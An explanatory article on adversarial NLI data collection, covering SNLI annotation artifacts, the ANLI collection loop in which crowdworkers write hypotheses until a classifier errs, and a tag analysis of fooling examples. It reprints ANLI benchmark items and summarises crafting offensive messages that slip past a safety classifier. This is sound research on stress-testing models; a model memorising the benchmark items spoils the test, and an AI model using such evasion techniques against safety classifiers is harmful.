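# Model-in-the-loop adversarial data collection for natural language inference: how annotators write hypotheses that fool a classifier

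## What is natural language inference, and why show annotators a model's prediction?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle which. The task goes back to a series of research competitions that began in the mid-2000s, where it was called "recognising textual entailment". Researchers have since used it to test whether a program understands text.

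In model-in-the-loop adversarial data collection, people try to write examples for this task that a program gets wrong. An annotator receives a premise and a target label, writes a hypothesis that fits, and then sees what a classifier (a program that assigns one of the three labels) predicts for the pair. If the prediction is correct, the annotator tries again. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the best-known dataset of this kind, ANLI, which they describe in *Adversarial NLI*. This way of collecting sentences is slow and somewhat counterintuitive, and the case for it rests on the problems with the quicker method.

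### The writing protocol of SNLI and MultiNLI

Before 2015, NLI datasets were small. Those from the early competitions held fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses.

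Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the model answers were:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
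- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The contradiction depends on an easily missed assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Dogs running through a field don't rule out other pets on a couch somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if both report the same sinking. If annotators never assumed a shared event, almost no sentences would contradict each other, but if they always assumed one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. The photograph solved this problem because both sentences describe the scene it shows, so the dogs and the pets are the same animals.

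For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the writer's. A label stood if at least three of the five people, counting the writer, agreed on it. That happened for 98% of these pairs, and the majority matched the writer's label for 91%. All five agreed on only 58%, so people often disagreed even about simple captions.

Captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI contains little about belief, time or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presents MultiNLI, which kept SNLI's protocol but took its premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Its 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs by writing three sentences for each premise: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct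 and one that was definitely incorrect. Agreement on relabelled pairs was almost the same as in SNLI.

No model took part in the writing of either corpus. A worker submitted three sentences and moved on to the next premise.

### What the workers' habits gave away

A classifier can predict NLI labels much better than chance from the hypothesis alone, even though each label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained simple text classifiers on the SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses without their premises. The SNLI classifier chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The MultiNLI classifier scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on the others, against a baseline of about 35%.

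Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and got 69% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Such a classifier is called a hypothesis-only model. It relies on annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people write that let it predict the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test.

Not every success of a hypothesis-only model is suspicious. Some hypotheses are true or false on general knowledge alone, and Poliak and colleagues found one dataset where a good part of the score seemed to come from there. In SNLI the giveaways are cruder. One way to find them is to take a word *w* and a label *l* and compute

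p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the word's appearances that fall in hypotheses with that label. With three equally common labels an uninformative word scores about a third. In the SNLI sample that they analysed, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times and scored 0.88 for contradiction. The reason is not hard to guess. Most captions show someone doing something, and the least effortful way to contradict that is to put the person to bed.

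Workers had habits for the other two labels too. For entailment, Gururangan and colleagues found that workers replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar") or simply deleted words from the premise. For neutral hypotheses, workers added a reason or purpose that the premise did not mention. This made the sentences longer, so length alone helps predict the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. The worked example about the dogs already contains several of these moves, with "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

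Language models produce similar patterns when given the same instructions, so bored crowdworkers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses using SNLI's instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on this text, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on the human-written corpus. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses. When asked for any sentence that fits the label, both people and models seem to write the most convenient one. As Poliak and colleagues had pointed out, the protocol gave workers no incentive to write anything less obvious.

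The artifacts inflated the scores even of NLI models that receive the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the examples their hypothesis-only model got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. On the matched genres of MultiNLI, the corresponding scores for the two groups were 87.6% and 64.1%. Some of that gap may exist because the second group is simply harder, and 64% is still well above chance, so these models were doing more than spotting stock words.

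Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the easy examples afterwards would work. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new giveaway. They preferred to intervene while people were still writing, and suggested, among other things, having baseline or adversarial systems flag sentences that rely on an overused trick.

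Another worry is that a model may learn the personal style of individual writers along with the task, since a few people often write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) gave a classifier the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They also tested classifiers on writers whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. On MultiNLI, it fell in roughly half the cases, by 5 points at most. Adding a few sentences from the missing writer to the MultiNLI training data hardly changed the result, which suggests that some writers' examples were simply harder. For NLI, then, personal style looks like a minor problem compared with the habits that all the writers shared. Geva and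 colleagues still advised having different people write the training and test sets, and ANLI does this for part of its test set.

### Two hopes for a model in the loop

The first hope in showing annotators the model's prediction is to collect examples that shortcuts cannot solve. Suppose a classifier trained on SNLI has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction. A worker who has to contradict the sentence about the dogs writes "Nobody is outdoors". The classifier correctly predicts contradiction, so the worker has to write another hypothesis. A hypothesis that does fool the classifier should have a label that does not follow from a stock word, and a model trained on many such hypotheses should rely less on stock words.

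This approach has limits even in theory. The classifier can only penalise shortcuts that it has learned. The problem with deleting every "no" could also return in another form. A worker who notices that negation pushes the prediction towards contradiction can put negation into entailed hypotheses instead, and if enough workers do so, negation becomes a cue for entailment. Whether this happens has to be measured, though Nie and colleagues did report that hypothesis-only models perform poorly on their test sets.

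The second hope is for a test that researchers can renew. GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MultiNLI, came out in early 2018, and models matched human scores on it in under a year. After that, a fixed test is not much use. With a model in the loop, researchers can replace the old model with a stronger one and ask people to write examples that fool it. Nie and colleagues call the result a "moving post". When Meta AI (2020) announced the dataset, while the company was still named Facebook, it went as far as to call the task "impossible to saturate".

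That can only be true of the procedure. The three rounds of examples that make up ANLI are as fixed as SNLI, and they have become less difficult for newer models, though more slowly than earlier datasets did. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested that year's Llama and Mistral models without the extra training that turns such models into chat assistants. The best reached 80% to 90% on some of the other NLI tests but did not pass 70% on ANLI's third round. When they read through 40 of the largest model's errors on MultiNLI, every one involved some ambiguity about the correct label, which is roughly what one would expect from a test that can no longer separate strong models. *Math Natural Language Inference* (July 2025) contrasted ordinary-language NLI with inference about mathematics, where models had not yet saturated its tests.

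If people keep trying to fool each new model, their success rate also provides a useful measurement. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Dynabench*, which describes a web platform that began collecting a fourth round of NLI examples. They also argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for any system that strangers will use.

Either hope could come true without the other. Annotators could keep fooling each new model with sentences full of new artifacts, or one good round of writing might stop a model from relying on shortcuts and never need repeating.

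Data collection can also put a linguist in the loop. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists study each batch of hypotheses, ban words that gave away the label and propose harder constructions for the next batch. The resulting examples were harder for models, lowering accuracy by about 5 points, but training on them did not improve performance on other datasets.

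### Forerunners

The adversarial part of the idea came from computer security contests, in which some teams built programs and others tried to break them. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted the format to language as "Build It Break It" in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. Breakers made small changes to real sentences, such as turning "I love this movie!" into "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a sentiment classifier would read "mad" as a complaint. They had studied the systems' output on sample sentences beforehand, but they did not see live predictions as they wrote.

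*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had 30 workers per round compete to teach a dragon in a text adventure game to follow commands. In this method, called Mechanical Turker Descent, each worker learned immediately whether the current dragon already got an example right. Among the early work, this comes closest to directly testing whether showing the prediction helps. With equal numbers of examples per worker, the main model's accuracy was 33.4% after ordinary paid collection, 38.6% after competition without feedback, and 40.2% after competition with feedback. The feedback helped a little, and the contest for a bonus seems to have helped more.

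In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked quiz enthusiasts to write questions that would fool a question-answering system. As they typed, the writers saw the system's top five guesses, with the influential words highlighted. One writer saw that naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl led the system to the correct answer, Johannes Brahms, so he described Pohl by his job instead, and the system switched to Chopin. People found the 1,213 questions no harder than normal ones. A neural model that the writers had not targeted was 32.4% accurate on the first batch, compared with 54.1% on normal questions.

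The work closest to ANLI is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, in which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier after each of three rounds, and also collected an equal number of ordinary offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a model. In samples of 100, profanity appeared in 13 of the ordinary messages and none of the first-round adversarial ones, while negation appeared in 12 and 23 respectively, and figurative language in 11 and 19. The classifiers were compared on F1, a measure that runs to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. On adversarial test messages, the classifier trained on adversarial messages scored 67.6 and one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. On ordinary test messages, the adversarially trained classifier did worse,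 scoring 83.7 against 88.0.

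## How does one round of collection work?

Nie and colleagues call their procedure HAMLET, for Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Entailment Training. They compare the writers to "white hat" hackers, who break into a system so that its owners can repair it. The repair in this case consists of training a new model on what the writers found. One round goes as follows:

1. The researchers choose a target model, which is a classifier that they have already trained on NLI data, and assemble a stock of premises.
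2. A writer receives one premise and one target label.
3. The writer submits a hypothesis that should have that label.
4. The target model predicts a label for the pair, and the writer sees the probability that it gives to each of the three labels.
5. If the model predicts the target label, the writer goes back to step 3 and tries again with the same premise and label. The job ends without success after 5 tries in the first round of ANLI, and after 10 in the second and third.
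6. If the model predicts any other label, the writing stops. The writer explains why the target label is right and why the model might have missed it.
7. Two or three other workers, the verifiers, check the label.
8. The researchers sort the examples into a training set, a development set (for comparing models while building them) and a test set.
9. They train a new target model on the new training set together with the older data, and begin the next round with it.

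The target model stays fixed during a round and changes only at step 9. For ANLI, this meant training a new model from scratch each time. Nie and colleagues left open whether a model could instead keep learning while the writers work.

The same loop can run against any classifier, for NLI or for another task with a fixed set of labels, because none of these steps depends on how the target model works inside. A model that generates free text is harder to use this way, because a question may have many good answers and step 5 requires a clear way to tell when an answer is wrong. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning generation into a multiple-choice task or asking the annotator whether the output is good enough.

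### Writing the hypothesis

The writers were Mechanical Turk workers. In the first round, one received a short Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist and editorial director of *El Mañana*, a newspaper in Nuevo Laredo. The passage gives the date of his death in March 2004 and names two other media outlets he worked for "prior to his assassination". The target label was entailment.

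To make the task easier to understand, Nie and colleagues described entailment as "definitely correct" given the premise, contradiction as "definitely incorrect", and neutral as "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect". The neutral wording differs slightly from that in SNLI and MultiNLI, which asked for something that might be true. In ANLI, a far-fetched hypothesis, such as that Mora García had once climbed Everest, is neutral as long as the premise doesn't rule it out.

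At least one writer took the wording literally. In a news passage from the third round, a man named Melton says that if there is no money for the payroll on 19 October, there definitely will be a week later. The writer had to produce a neutral hypothesis and stated as fact that the company would miss the first date and pay on the second. The model predicted entailment. In the explanation, the writer pointed to Melton's "if" and repeated the phrase about being neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

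The feedback in step 4 consists of three numbers. Write p(l) for the probability that the model gives to label l. The three probabilities add up to 1, and the model's prediction is the label with the highest one:

prediction = the label l for which p(l) is largest.

The writer succeeds when the model gives another label a higher probability than the target label. If the target's probability is above one half, the model is still right, and if it is below one third, the model is wrong. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two labels. The writer can use these probabilities to see progress before succeeding. If a change of wording lowers the target's probability from 0.97 to 0.70, the hypothesis has still failed, but the change was probably a good idea.

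The paper prints only the successful hypothesis for the Mora García example, so the two failed attempts below and their probabilities are invented to show how the feedback might guide a writer. The writer starts with "Someone killed Roberto Javier Mora García", and the model gives entailment a probability of 0.97. This example is too easy because killing and assassination are close in meaning and often appear in the same texts. The writer then tries "Mora García's death was the work of another person", and entailment drops to 0.71, with most of the remainder on neutral. The probability of entailment falls as the hypothesis moves away from the usual vocabulary of murder.

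The published hypothesis goes further in that direction: "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model predicted neutral, so the writer succeeded. The number of tries is unknown, but several would not be unusual, since the model erred on about three in ten hypotheses in the first round and about one in six later.

The sentence is odd English, because "lay waste to" usually describes what armies do to cities and fields, and hardly anyone would use it for the murder of one man. But the label depends only on whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, and an assassination does require another individual who destroys the victim. Unusual phrasing of this kind helps writers fool the model because they can keep the meaning while avoiding words the model has learned to connect with it.

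### Explaining the error

When a statement fooled the system, its writer had to explain why it belonged to its category and why it was difficult for the system. The writer of the Mora García hypothesis explained that an assassination means somebody else did it, and that the system probably did not recognise "laid waste".

The second half of such an explanation is a guess, because the writer has seen only three probabilities per attempt, not how the model produced them. The idiom may have misled the model, but so may the phrase "another individual", since the passage never mentions a killer. The writer could test this by resubmitting the sentence with "killed" in place of the idiom, but has no reason to, because the loop ends at the first success.

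Many writers explained why their label was correct but not why the model might have got it wrong. In the sample record that Nie and colleagues publish with the data, the premise describes Javier Torres, a boxer born in Artesia, California, who was on the Mexican Olympic team. The hypothesis is "Javier was born in Mexico", and the label is contradiction. The writer explains that the paragraph gives California as the birthplace, but doesn't suggest what fooled the model. A possible reason is that the passage calls Torres Mexican American and connects him with a Mexican team.

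For the fourth round, on their Dynabench platform, Kiela and colleagues changed this part of the procedure to ask writers for two separate explanations, one of the label and one of the model's mistake. The platform also shows writers an estimate of how much each word contributed to the model's prediction, calculated with a method called integrated gradients. A writer who thinks an idiom fooled the model can at least check that theory against these estimates.

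### Checking the label

At this point, only the writer has said that the target label is right. That is tolerable in ordinary crowdsourcing, and for SNLI other workers relabeled only about a tenth of the pairs. It would be a serious problem in an adversarial loop, where a mistake by either the model or the writer can make the prediction differ from the target label. If a writer asked for an entailed sentence writes a neutral one by mistake, a good model predicts neutral and the loop counts this as fooling the model.

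Suppose, for illustration, that writers mislabel 5 of every 100 hypotheses and that the model finds the correct label 90% of the time. The model makes 9.5 real errors on the 95 correctly labelled hypotheses. It also gets 4.5 of the 5 mislabelled ones right, but these look like errors because the model disagrees with the writer's label. Almost a third of the hypotheses that seem to fool the model are therefore writers' mistakes. If the model's accuracy rises to 95% and writers mislabel at the same rate, real and false errors become equally common, at 4.75 each. Verification therefore matters more as the target model improves.

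In ANLI, two verifiers first judge each pair that seems to have fooled the model. If both choose the writer's label, they confirm it. If they split, a third verifier breaks the tie. The possible results, and what happens to each kind of example, are these:

| Model's prediction | Verifiers' choices | Label in the dataset | Where the example goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target label | No verification | The writer's | Training set only |
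| Another label | The first two both choose the writer's label | The writer's | Training, development or test set |
| Another label | One of the first two and the third choose the writer's label | The writer's | Training, development or test set |
| Another label | Two verifiers agree on a different label | The verifiers' | Training set only |
| Another label | No two verifiers agree | None | Discarded |

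Under these rules, a label stands when two verifiers choose it. The writer's label does not count as a vote, whereas in SNLI it was one of five votes. With three labels and three verifiers, an example is discarded only if each verifier chooses a different label.

Both verifiers chose entailment for the Mora García pair, so it passed at the first stage. It counts as a fooling example because the target model got it wrong and the verifiers confirmed the label. It is in the development set of the first round, A1.

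In one pair from the second round, the premise defines a melee weapon as one for fighting at close range and distinguishes it from ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The target label was contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. The first verifier chose contradiction and the second chose neutral, so the pair went to a third, who chose contradiction, and the label stood. Neutral was also a reasonable choice, because people can throw a dagger, and defining a weapon by its purpose does not quite settle whether it is also good for something else.

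If two verifiers in the journalist's case had decided that "laid waste to" leaves open whether there was a killing, they would have overruled the writer. The pair would have entered the training set as a neutral example, and the model's prediction would have been correct. Verifiers can also overrule a writer by agreeing on the one label that neither the writer nor the model chose. The model is still wrong about such a pair, and two people support the label, but Nie and colleagues kept these pairs out of the development and test sets.

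### Pay and bonus

Writers received a standard rate, which rose from round to round as the model became harder to fool, plus a bonus for every hypothesis that the model got wrong and verifiers confirmed. Meta AI's announcement of the dataset described the bonus as a bigger reward for fooling the model, omitting the most important condition, that verifiers had to confirm the hypothesis. Without that condition, the easiest way to earn the bonus would have been to ignore the target label and write anything the model would label differently.

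The condition does not remove every temptation to submit a false success, which still ends the job at once. A tired writer on the seventh of ten tries may be glad of that even without the bonus. But an honest success also ends the job, and it pays more.

Nie and colleagues think this arrangement gave people better reasons to do good work than ordinary crowdsourcing does. That is plausible, since earlier protocols required so little of workers. ANLI's writers differed from SNLI's in at least two ways, because they saw the model's prediction and could earn a bonus tied to it. The dataset alone can't be used to separate the effects of these differences. In the text-adventure experiment by Yang and colleagues, the bonus seemed to matter more.

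### What goes into training, development and test sets

In Adversarial NLI, the development and test sets contain only examples that fooled the target model, but the training sets consist mostly of examples that did not. Potts (2020), in *Natural language inference*, a notebook for a Stanford course, compared each example's label with the target model's prediction. The two matched for 82.1% of the training examples in A1, 93.2% in A2 and 91.6% in A3, but for none of the development examples.

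In a few of those matches, verifiers overruled the writer and sided with the model. The rest are failed attempts, which enter the training set with the writer's unchecked label. Nie and colleagues concede that this probably makes the training data noisy. They kept the failed attempts because even a hypothesis that does not fool the model may help train a later one. Leaving the labels unchecked also saved a good deal of money, since checking them would have meant paying two or three more people for each of well over 100,000 failures.

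The BERT model targeted in the first round scores exactly 0% on the A1 test set, because the strict rule for test sets excluded any example it got right. The score therefore doesn't measure how good the model was.

The researchers balanced the labels in the development and test sets but not in the training sets. Across the three rounds, 42% of the training examples are neutral, 32% are entailment and 26% are contradiction. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right 42% of the time on the training data but only a third of the time on the test data. In the third round, the researchers also balanced the sources of the premises. That round's test set has 402 entailed, 402 neutral and 396 contradictory hypotheses, which matches 200 examples from each of six sources, with each 200 split into 67, 67 and 66.

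Part of each test set comes from "exclusive" writers, whose work never appears in the training data, as Geva and colleagues had advised. The rest comes from writers whose work may also be in the training set. If a model is much less accurate on the exclusive writers' examples than on the rest, it has probably learned the other writers' habits. A separate field in the released data marks the exclusive writers' examples.

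All development and test examples, and some training examples, come with their writer's explanation. This follows from step 6, because writers gave explanations only when they seemed to have fooled the model. Nie and colleagues also released the test labels so that researchers could run as many comparisons as they liked, but asked them not to tune their models on the test sets. They also ruled out training on the development sets of the first two rounds and then reporting a better score on the third.

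### The three rounds

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | One BERT-Large model | Several RoBERTa-Large models, one drawn at random each turn | Several RoBERTa-Large models, one drawn at random each turn |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Premise sources | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, WikiHow, RTE |
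| Premises (approx.) | 2,100 | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| Maximum tries | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 that learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. Researchers then trained them on labelled pairs to make them NLI classifiers. RoBERTa is the stronger of the two. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and its NLI version treats a claim as the hypothesis and the evidence for or against it as the premise.

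The data contains about nine examples per premise in A1 and about seventeen in the later rounds. Failed attempts account for much of this high ratio, because a single job could produce several hypotheses.

The premises in Round 1 are Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters. Nie and colleagues took them from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, using either the passages that came with its questions or others that a keyword search found for the same questions. They wanted several sentences per premise because they expected longer premises to lead to harder examples. SNLI's premises are captions that average 14 tokens (words and punctuation marks). ANLI's longer premises would probably have made it a harder dataset even if writers had never seen a model's predictions, so the loop is not the only possible reason when a model does worse on ANLI than on SNLI.

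For Round 2, the researchers found the RoBERTa training settings that performed best on the A1 development set, then trained several models with those settings, each from a different random starting point. At every turn, the program picked one of these models at random to judge the writer's hypothesis.

Researchers use several models because each has its own accidental weaknesses. With a single model, a writer who finds a weakness can exploit it on one premise after another and fill the dataset with examples of it. When the model keeps changing, a trick that works on only one model will usually fail.

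Drawing a model at random for each attempt is a fairly weak safeguard, because a hypothesis only has to fool the model drawn. One that would fool two out of five models succeeds in 40% of draws. The draw also makes the feedback harder to interpret. If the probability of the target label falls from one attempt to the next, the new wording may be better, or the new model may be less confident.

Most successes did not depend on which model the writer happened to face. In the 2020 results from Nie and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on the same data as the second round's target models scored 19.3% on the A2 test set, and the corresponding model for the third round scored 20.4% on A3. Guessing would have given about 33%, and the scores should have been much higher if the examples had exploited only the quirks of single models. So roughly four in five test examples fooled a given model of this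 kind, whether or not it was the one the writer had faced. When Williams, Thrush and Kiela later needed a single model to represent each group in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), they picked one at random.

In round 3, the target models were again RoBERTa models, now also trained on the A2 training set. The premises changed more. Besides Wikipedia, the researchers used news articles from a web crawl, children's books and very short stories, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, how-to instructions from WikiHow, and the longer passages from an earlier textual entailment competition (RTE). They wanted to see how well the models would handle kinds of text that the previous rounds had not covered.

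The rounds are hard to compare because several things changed between them. Between the first and the second (A2), the type of model, its training data, the number of tries and the pay all changed. Between the second and the third (A3), the type of model and the number of tries stayed the same, but the sources of the premises changed. The fairest comparison is between A2 and the Wikipedia part of A3, where the main difference is that A3's target models were also trained on A2. That part of A3 has about 1,000 premises, 19,920 training examples and 200 examples each for development and testing.

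Each new set of examples is small compared with the older data. SNLI and MultiNLI together have about 943,000 training examples, and the A1 training set adds less than 2% to that. Nie and colleagues repeated the ANLI examples in the training mixture to give them more weight, a detail they consider important for reproducing their results.

For the fourth round, Kiela and colleagues again drew the premises from Wikipedia, this time from a more varied selection of its featured articles. They also replaced the group of near-identical models with two models of different architectures. Models that differ only in their random starting point share most of their weaknesses, as the scores of around 20% suggest, so a dataset built against them may be fitted to that one type of model.

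## What do annotators write that fools the model?

The 3,200 pairs in ANLI's development sets are all examples that fooled a model. Williams and colleagues (2022) sorted all of them by inference type, the kind of reasoning a person needs to reach the correct label.

### The tagging scheme

The scheme has 40 tags under five main types: numerical, basic, reference, tricky and reasoning. Another group marks imperfections such as spelling mistakes and doubtful labels. The tags are nested up to four levels deep, so an example about someone's birthday can be tagged as numerical, then cardinal, then about ages. An example can have several tags, and the main annotator gave each one 2.25 on average.

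An expert with ten years' training in linguistics applied a tag only when a person would need the phenomenon to reach the label. If a premise is full of dates but the label doesn't depend on any of them, the example is not tagged as numerical. A program that searches for digits can't make that judgement, so the expert tagged everything by hand, which took several hundred hours.

A second expert tagged 300 of the examples, 100 from each round. The two experts counted as agreeing if both used a tag on an example or neither did. By this measure, they agreed 72% of the time on the main types and 91% on the more specific tags. In the 2020 preprint, Williams and colleagues had reported 92% for the main types and 75% for the specific tags, based on 200 examples. The preprint's two figures may be swapped. Most specific tags are rare, and two people who rarely use a tag will agree on nearly every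 example, so agreement should be higher for the specific tags.

For the same reason, 91% is less impressive than it sounds. The experts agreed about idioms on 96.3% of the examples, but one used the tag seven times and the other six, and the agreement rate implies that they both applied it to only one example. The numerical type is much more reliable. The experts used it 94 and 112 times, with about 86 examples in common. They agreed on reasoning 59% of the time, but two people tagging at random at the same rates would agree about 54% of the time. Much of that disagreement was about outside facts, a tag the first expert used 61 times and the second 174. The figures below are therefore more reliable for numbers than for reasoning.

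### The five types, with examples

Many numerical examples require subtraction. One premise gives the cricketer John Barnard's birth and death dates as 6 July 1794 and 17 November 1878, and the hypothesis is that he "died before his fifth birthday". To recognise the contradiction, a model has to work out that Barnard lived to 84, or at least that the dates are more than five years apart. The target model predicted neutral.

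Sometimes the arithmetic also depends on today's date. Another premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film, as a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The writer needed an entailed hypothesis and wrote "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." Recognizing the entailment requires connecting the title to both films and using 2019 as the current year. The target model predicted contradiction, which would be reasonable if the title referred to only one film. The label is now out of date, because in 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old.

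Counting is a rarer kind of numerical inference. In one example, the premise names Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector as the founders of the Demand Institute, and the hypothesis is that "two men" founded it. A model has to count the names and recognize that Mark and Jonathan are usually men's names. The target model predicted neutral.

The basic type includes synonyms, comparisons, negation, "and" and "or", cause and effect, and idioms. One premise is advice to golfers to aim for the upslope because uphill putts are easier than downhill ones. The hypothesis, "Upslope putts are simple to do", is neutral because an easier putt can still be hard. The target model predicted entailment, so it failed to distinguish a comparison from a plain description.

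To understand an idiom, a model has to recognise that the phrase doesn't mean what its words mean separately. In one story, a man can't find his money because it has all been spent. The hypothesis is "The money got up and walked away." Money that walks away has usually disappeared without explanation. The confirmed label is neutral, but the model predicted contradiction, which isn't absurd, since the story explains where the money went.

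Reference examples depend on working out who or what a word stands for. In a short story from the third round, a tutor named Tim has a difficult student, cannot get through to "him", and has to give up. The annotator changed the pronoun and wrote "Tim gave up on her eventually." Detecting the contradiction requires linking this "him" to the student and recognizing that "her" cannot be the same person. The target model predicted entailment.

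The tricky type includes reordered sentences, wordplay and inferences from what a speaker chose to say. In one premise, a man named Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction, while the model predicted entailment. Entailment is correct in strict logic, because anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it. But in conversation "some" usually suggests "not all", because a speaker who knew it was all would have said so. The contradiction label relies on this inference, which linguists call a scalar implicature, rather than on strict logic.

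Lists raise a similar problem. In one example, the premise is that linguistics analyses language form, language meaning and language in context, and the hypothesis is that linguistics is concerned only with form and meaning. A model only has to detect that the third item is missing. In a harder case, the premise mentions William Faulkner's novel *The Sound and the Fury*, and the hypothesis is that Two Chainz, a rapper, wrote it. This is a contradiction only if the reader assumes that the premise would have named any other author.

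One hypothesis that uses wordplay, about the wrestling show *Raw*, is "Raw is not an anagram of war". The target model wrongly predicted entailment. The premise is irrelevant, and a model has to compare the letters of two short words, which is awkward for BERT and RoBERTa because they process text as whole words or fragments of words.

Reasoning examples require knowledge that neither sentence contains. In one example from the third round, a news report describes a motorcyclist who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The report doesn't say this, but readers know that lampposts don't move, so the label is entailment. The model predicted neutral. In another example, a fitness programme began in Los Angeles, and the hypothesis is that its creators did not start it in a Latin American country. Labelling this pair correctly requires knowing that Los Angeles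 is in the United States.

This type also covers judgements of plausibility. In one premise, the Indian politician Kota Ramakrishna Karanth is the elder brother of a novelist. The hypothesis that Karanth's brother was "a novelist and a politician" is quite likely in such a family, but the premise doesn't establish it, so the label is neutral. The model predicted entailment. Both occupations appear in the premise, and a model has to match each one to the right brother.

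### How common each type is

The table shows the share of examples with each tag, first by round and then by label across all three rounds. The label columns are calculated from the shares that Williams and colleagues published. The columns add up to more than 100% because many examples have several tags.

| Main type | A1 | A2 | A3 | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
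| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 36% | 20% | 42% |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 50% | 36% | 38% |
| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 26% | 18% | 40% |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 51% | 91% | 43% |

Reasoning is the most common type in every round, and nine in ten neutral examples have it. This is partly a result of the tagging scheme, since a neutral hypothesis usually adds something that the premise leaves open, as with the politician's brother, and the annotator could then tag how plausible the addition was. Contradictions rely more on numbers and tricky language, which makes sense because a writer can contradict a premise by changing a date or inserting "only".

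Idioms such as "laid waste to" are rare. The label depended on an idiom in 0.3% of A1 examples and 2.2% of A3 examples.

In the original ANLI paper, Nie and colleagues tagged 500 examples per round with a simpler scheme and got different figures. They tagged 38% of the A1 sample and 32% of the A2 sample as numerical. For A3, they report 10% in their table and 17% in their text. The later figures are better to use because they cover every development example.

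### Do writers drop a trick once the model learns it?

Williams and colleagues describe how the rounds should work. The first target model was often wrong about numbers, so writers used them often in A1. Training on A1 should make the next model better at numbers, so writers should fool it with them less often, and fewer numerical examples should reach the later development sets. The fall in the share of numerical examples from 40.8% to 20.3% seems to fit this account.

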